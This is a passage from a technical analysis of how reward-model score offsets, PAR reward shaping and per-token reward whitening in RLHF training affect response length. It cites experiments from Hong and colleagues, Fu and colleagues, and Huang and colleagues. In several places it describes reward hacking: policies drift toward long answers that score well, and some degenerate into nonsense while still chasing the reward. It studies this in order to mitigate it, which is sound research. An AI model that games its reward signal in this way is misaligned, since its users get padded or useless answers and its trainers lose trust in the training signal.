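This fixes c but not b(x), because high scores on one prompt can offset low scores on another. The raw scores in the first table would give a penalty of 2² = 4. Subtracting 2 from each would reduce the penalty to zero but leave the recipe answers 8 points ahead.

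Hong and colleagues had a different purpose. They argue that reward models generalise badly when their hidden states, the internal numbers from which the head calculates a score, vary too much in size. They write that the penalty pushes back on each response in proportion to its own score, which would restrain extreme scores. But differentiating the formula gives a push proportional to the batch average, the same for every score in the batch. The hidden states did vary less in size with the penalty, so something else must explain this. It may be that the head in their formula has no bias, so the model has to adjust the overall level of its scores through weights that also affect the differences between them.

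The penalty was followed by a large change in length. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the leave-one-out method, using 8-billion-parameter reward models with and without the penalty. The results on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

| Model | Average length | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.6% |
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.4% |
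| Trained with the penalised reward model | 1,337 | 9.0% |

The level of the scores cannot explain the 39% difference between the last two rows, because the leave-one-out baseline cancelled both c and b(x). The two reward models must have ranked or spaced responses to the same prompt differently.

Results on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, support this. Its hard pairs set a plain correct answer against a more detailed or heavily formatted wrong one, and its easy pairs do the reverse. When Hong and colleagues raised the penalty weight from 0.0001 to 0.01, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 55.7% on hard pairs and fell from 87.4% to 81.9% on easy ones, while overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. A weaker preference for long, elaborate answers would produce this pattern.

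It is less certain how much of the shortening came from the penalty. The ordinary reward model was a checkpoint released by Skywork's developers, while Hong and colleagues trained the model with the penalty on the same comparisons, so other differences in training could have contributed.

### Subtracting a reference score before a sigmoid

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, combine centring with a limit on the reward. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), scores a response y and a reference answer to the same prompt, then passes the difference through the logistic function, also called the sigmoid:

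reward = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) )

PAR's reward is the reward model's predicted probability that the response would beat a reference answer. This probability is computed from the response's score minus the reference answer's score, and the subtraction removes both c and b(x). By default, the reference model writes ten reference answers for each prompt, and PAR averages the ten probabilities.

Without the sigmoid, the choice of centre would not affect the best policy. The sigmoid is steepest at zero and nearly flat far from it, so the same one-point lead is worth much more near the centre. Take the earlier example of a 100-token response with a score of 1 and a 300-token response with a score of 2. The reference model chooses the long one 30% of the time. Suppose that β is 0.1 and the reference answer scores 1:

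| Reward | Short response | Long response | Average length under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid of the raw score | 0.731 | 0.881 | 231 tokens |
| Sigmoid after adding 5 to every score | 0.998 | 0.999 | 161 tokens |
| Sigmoid after subtracting 5 from every score | 0.018 | 0.047 | 173 tokens |
| PAR, with any constant added to every score | 0.500 | 0.731 | 262 tokens |

In the middle two rows, the rewards are almost equal, so the KL penalty keeps the average response close to its starting length of 160 tokens. Without PAR's subtraction, a response-level offset applied before a sigmoid can therefore change length by changing how strongly training favours the better response.

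The sigmoid also limits how much a learned length coefficient can raise the reward. If the coefficient is 0.01 points per token, a response as long as the reference answer and otherwise equal to it gets 0.50. One that is 300 tokens longer gets 0.95, and another 300 tokens add less than 0.05. With centring alone, the reward would have kept rising by 3 points for every 300 tokens.

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other treatments by training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, compared each model's AlpacaEval answers with those of the starting model:

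| Treatment of the scores | Offset removed | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 899 | 50.0% |
| None | Neither | 2,008 | 0.4% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | c | 3,183 | 0.1% |
| Running minimum and maximum | c | 1,159 | 70.9% |
| Squared scores penalised in reward model training | c and b(x), approximately | 1,868 | 0.0% |
| Log of a sigmoid, centred on a high reference score | c and b(x) | 1,556 | 53.8% |
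| PAR | c and b(x) | 1,207 | 75.4% |

Removing the constant c did not reliably keep answers short. The run that subtracted a running mean produced longer answers than the run with no treatment. The run that subtracted a running minimum and divided by the range produced much shorter ones, although both treatments are linear and remove c. The range of scores is usually several times their standard deviation, so dividing by it shrinks the rewards relative to the KL penalty. This is a likely reason for the better result, since Fu and colleagues also found that raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 improved win rates.

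The penalty on squared scores gives further evidence about centring in the reward model. It adds r₁² + r₂² to the loss for each pair, which equals

½ ( r₁ + r₂ )² + ½ ( r₁ − r₂ )²

The first part is half of Eisenstein and colleagues' term, and the second discourages large gaps. Answers from this run averaged 1,868, a little below the untreated run's average, and lost every comparison.

Some of these lengths come from models that had stopped giving sensible answers. Asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace, the untreated model wrote about "captivating cosmic threads" and "adaptive aeronautical nebulae". When Fu and colleagues selected each run's best checkpoint, all the treatments had length-controlled win rates between 69% and 72%. PAR therefore delayed the collapse without improving the best result. The paper gives no lengths for these checkpoints. Before any treatment is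 applied, the training code also subtracts 0.01 points for every token beyond 300, so the lengths do not depend on the reward model alone.

Other runs come closer to testing centring by itself, because they changed the centre of the function and kept its shape, as in the example above. Bounded rewards gave higher win rates with the reference score subtracted than without it, and PAR with only one reference answer did significantly better than a sigmoid of the raw score. But Fu and colleagues report rewards and win rates for these runs, not lengths, so the predicted effect on length remains untested in them.

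They also repeated the untreated, mean-and-deviation and minimum-and-maximum runs with GRPO, whose own normalisation cancels the shifts and changes of scale that distinguish these treatments. As expected, the three runs had similar rewards throughout training, and none showed the collapse seen with PPO. The large differences between the same treatments under PPO must therefore come from the reward's scale or the critic, not from a change in how the treatments rank responses.

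### Rescaling the reward at every token

Each method so far shifts a score that a response receives once. PPO code can also normalise rewards after assigning them to individual tokens, and the total shift then depends on the response's length. Most tokens receive only a small KL term, and the last also receives the reward model's score.

OpenAI's 2019 code contains a function called "whiten", which subtracts the mean of a set of values and divides by the standard deviation. The code does this to both the advantages and the per-token rewards, but for the rewards it then adds the original mean back. (Huang and colleagues explain the switch that controls this the wrong way round, but the code is clear.) In a test in their blog post, nine rewards between 1.2 and 2.0 become values between 0.05 and 3.15, and the mean stays at 1.6.

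This sounds like a change of scale alone, but it also adds a constant to every token. With μ and σ now standing for the mean and standard deviation of the token rewards, each reward r becomes

(r − μ) / σ + μ = r / σ + μ · (1 − 1/σ)

The last term is a per-token offset, which is zero only if μ is 0 or σ is 1. When σ is below 1, the offset has the opposite sign to μ, so a positive average reward adds a penalty for each token and a negative one adds a bonus.

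Suppose a batch contains two responses of 40 and 60 tokens with the same score, paid at the last token, and no KL penalty. With a score of 2, the mean over all 100 tokens is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.28, which gives an offset of about −0.10 per token:

| Score of both responses | Total for 40 tokens | Total for 60 tokens | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.03 | 0.97 | Short |
| −2 | −3.03 | −0.97 | Long |

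Raising both responses' scores by 4, from −2 to 2, reverses which response training favours. The reward model's arbitrary constant is added only once per response, but the whitening step converts part of it into a per-token offset. Dividing by 0.28 alone would leave the two responses tied in both rows.

The offset affects response length only if responses differ in length and the offset stops at the end token. In the 2019 code, all responses and their reward sequences had the same length, because the program always sampled 24 tokens, even after an end token. Each response therefore received the offset 24 times. Newer programs let responses end early and fill the remaining positions with padding. If the program leaves the offset on the padding, short and long responses still receive it the same number of times. If the program sets padding rewards to zero, a positive offset rewards longer responses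 and a negative offset penalises them.

*The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO* (2023) argues that whitening the rewards makes no difference, because the critic can learn to predict whatever the whitening adds. The post is right about a constant added once per response, since the amount still to come is the same at every point in the text. But the remaining total of a per-token constant depends on how many tokens are left. The post acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests that the critic can roughly predict the remaining length.

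But even an accurate prediction leaves the incentive in place. Suppose the offset is −0.1 per token and the critic's prediction includes −2 for an expected 20 more tokens. If the policy ends the response with the next token, the offset contributes only −0.1, so the end token's advantage includes +1.9 from the 19 tokens avoided.

Normalising the advantages does not create this incentive. A constant subtracted from a token's advantage affects only that token's update, where it cancels on average, whereas a constant in a token's reward also enters the advantages of earlier tokens. Subtracting the mean advantage therefore favours neither longer nor shorter responses on average, as long as the program does not also divide each response's loss by its length.

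In Huang and colleagues' summarisation runs, models trained with reward whitening wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons against human-written ones. At similar lengths, models trained with and without whitening performed about equally well, so the lower win rate seems to come mostly from the shorter summaries.

The direction of the effect fits the offset in the formula. The reward model's scores rose during training, and when average rewards are positive and their standard deviation is below 1, the offset is a penalty on each token. A change in scale is a weaker explanation here than in the earlier experiments, because whitening rescales the score and the KL penalty together, and normalising the advantages then removes this common scale from the policy's update. The scale still affects the critic, because whitening can make the critic's targets larger while PPO's limit on how far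 its predictions move in one update stays at 0.2. Repeating the test but dividing only by the standard deviation would separate the two explanations, since this keeps the change of scale and leaves out the offset.
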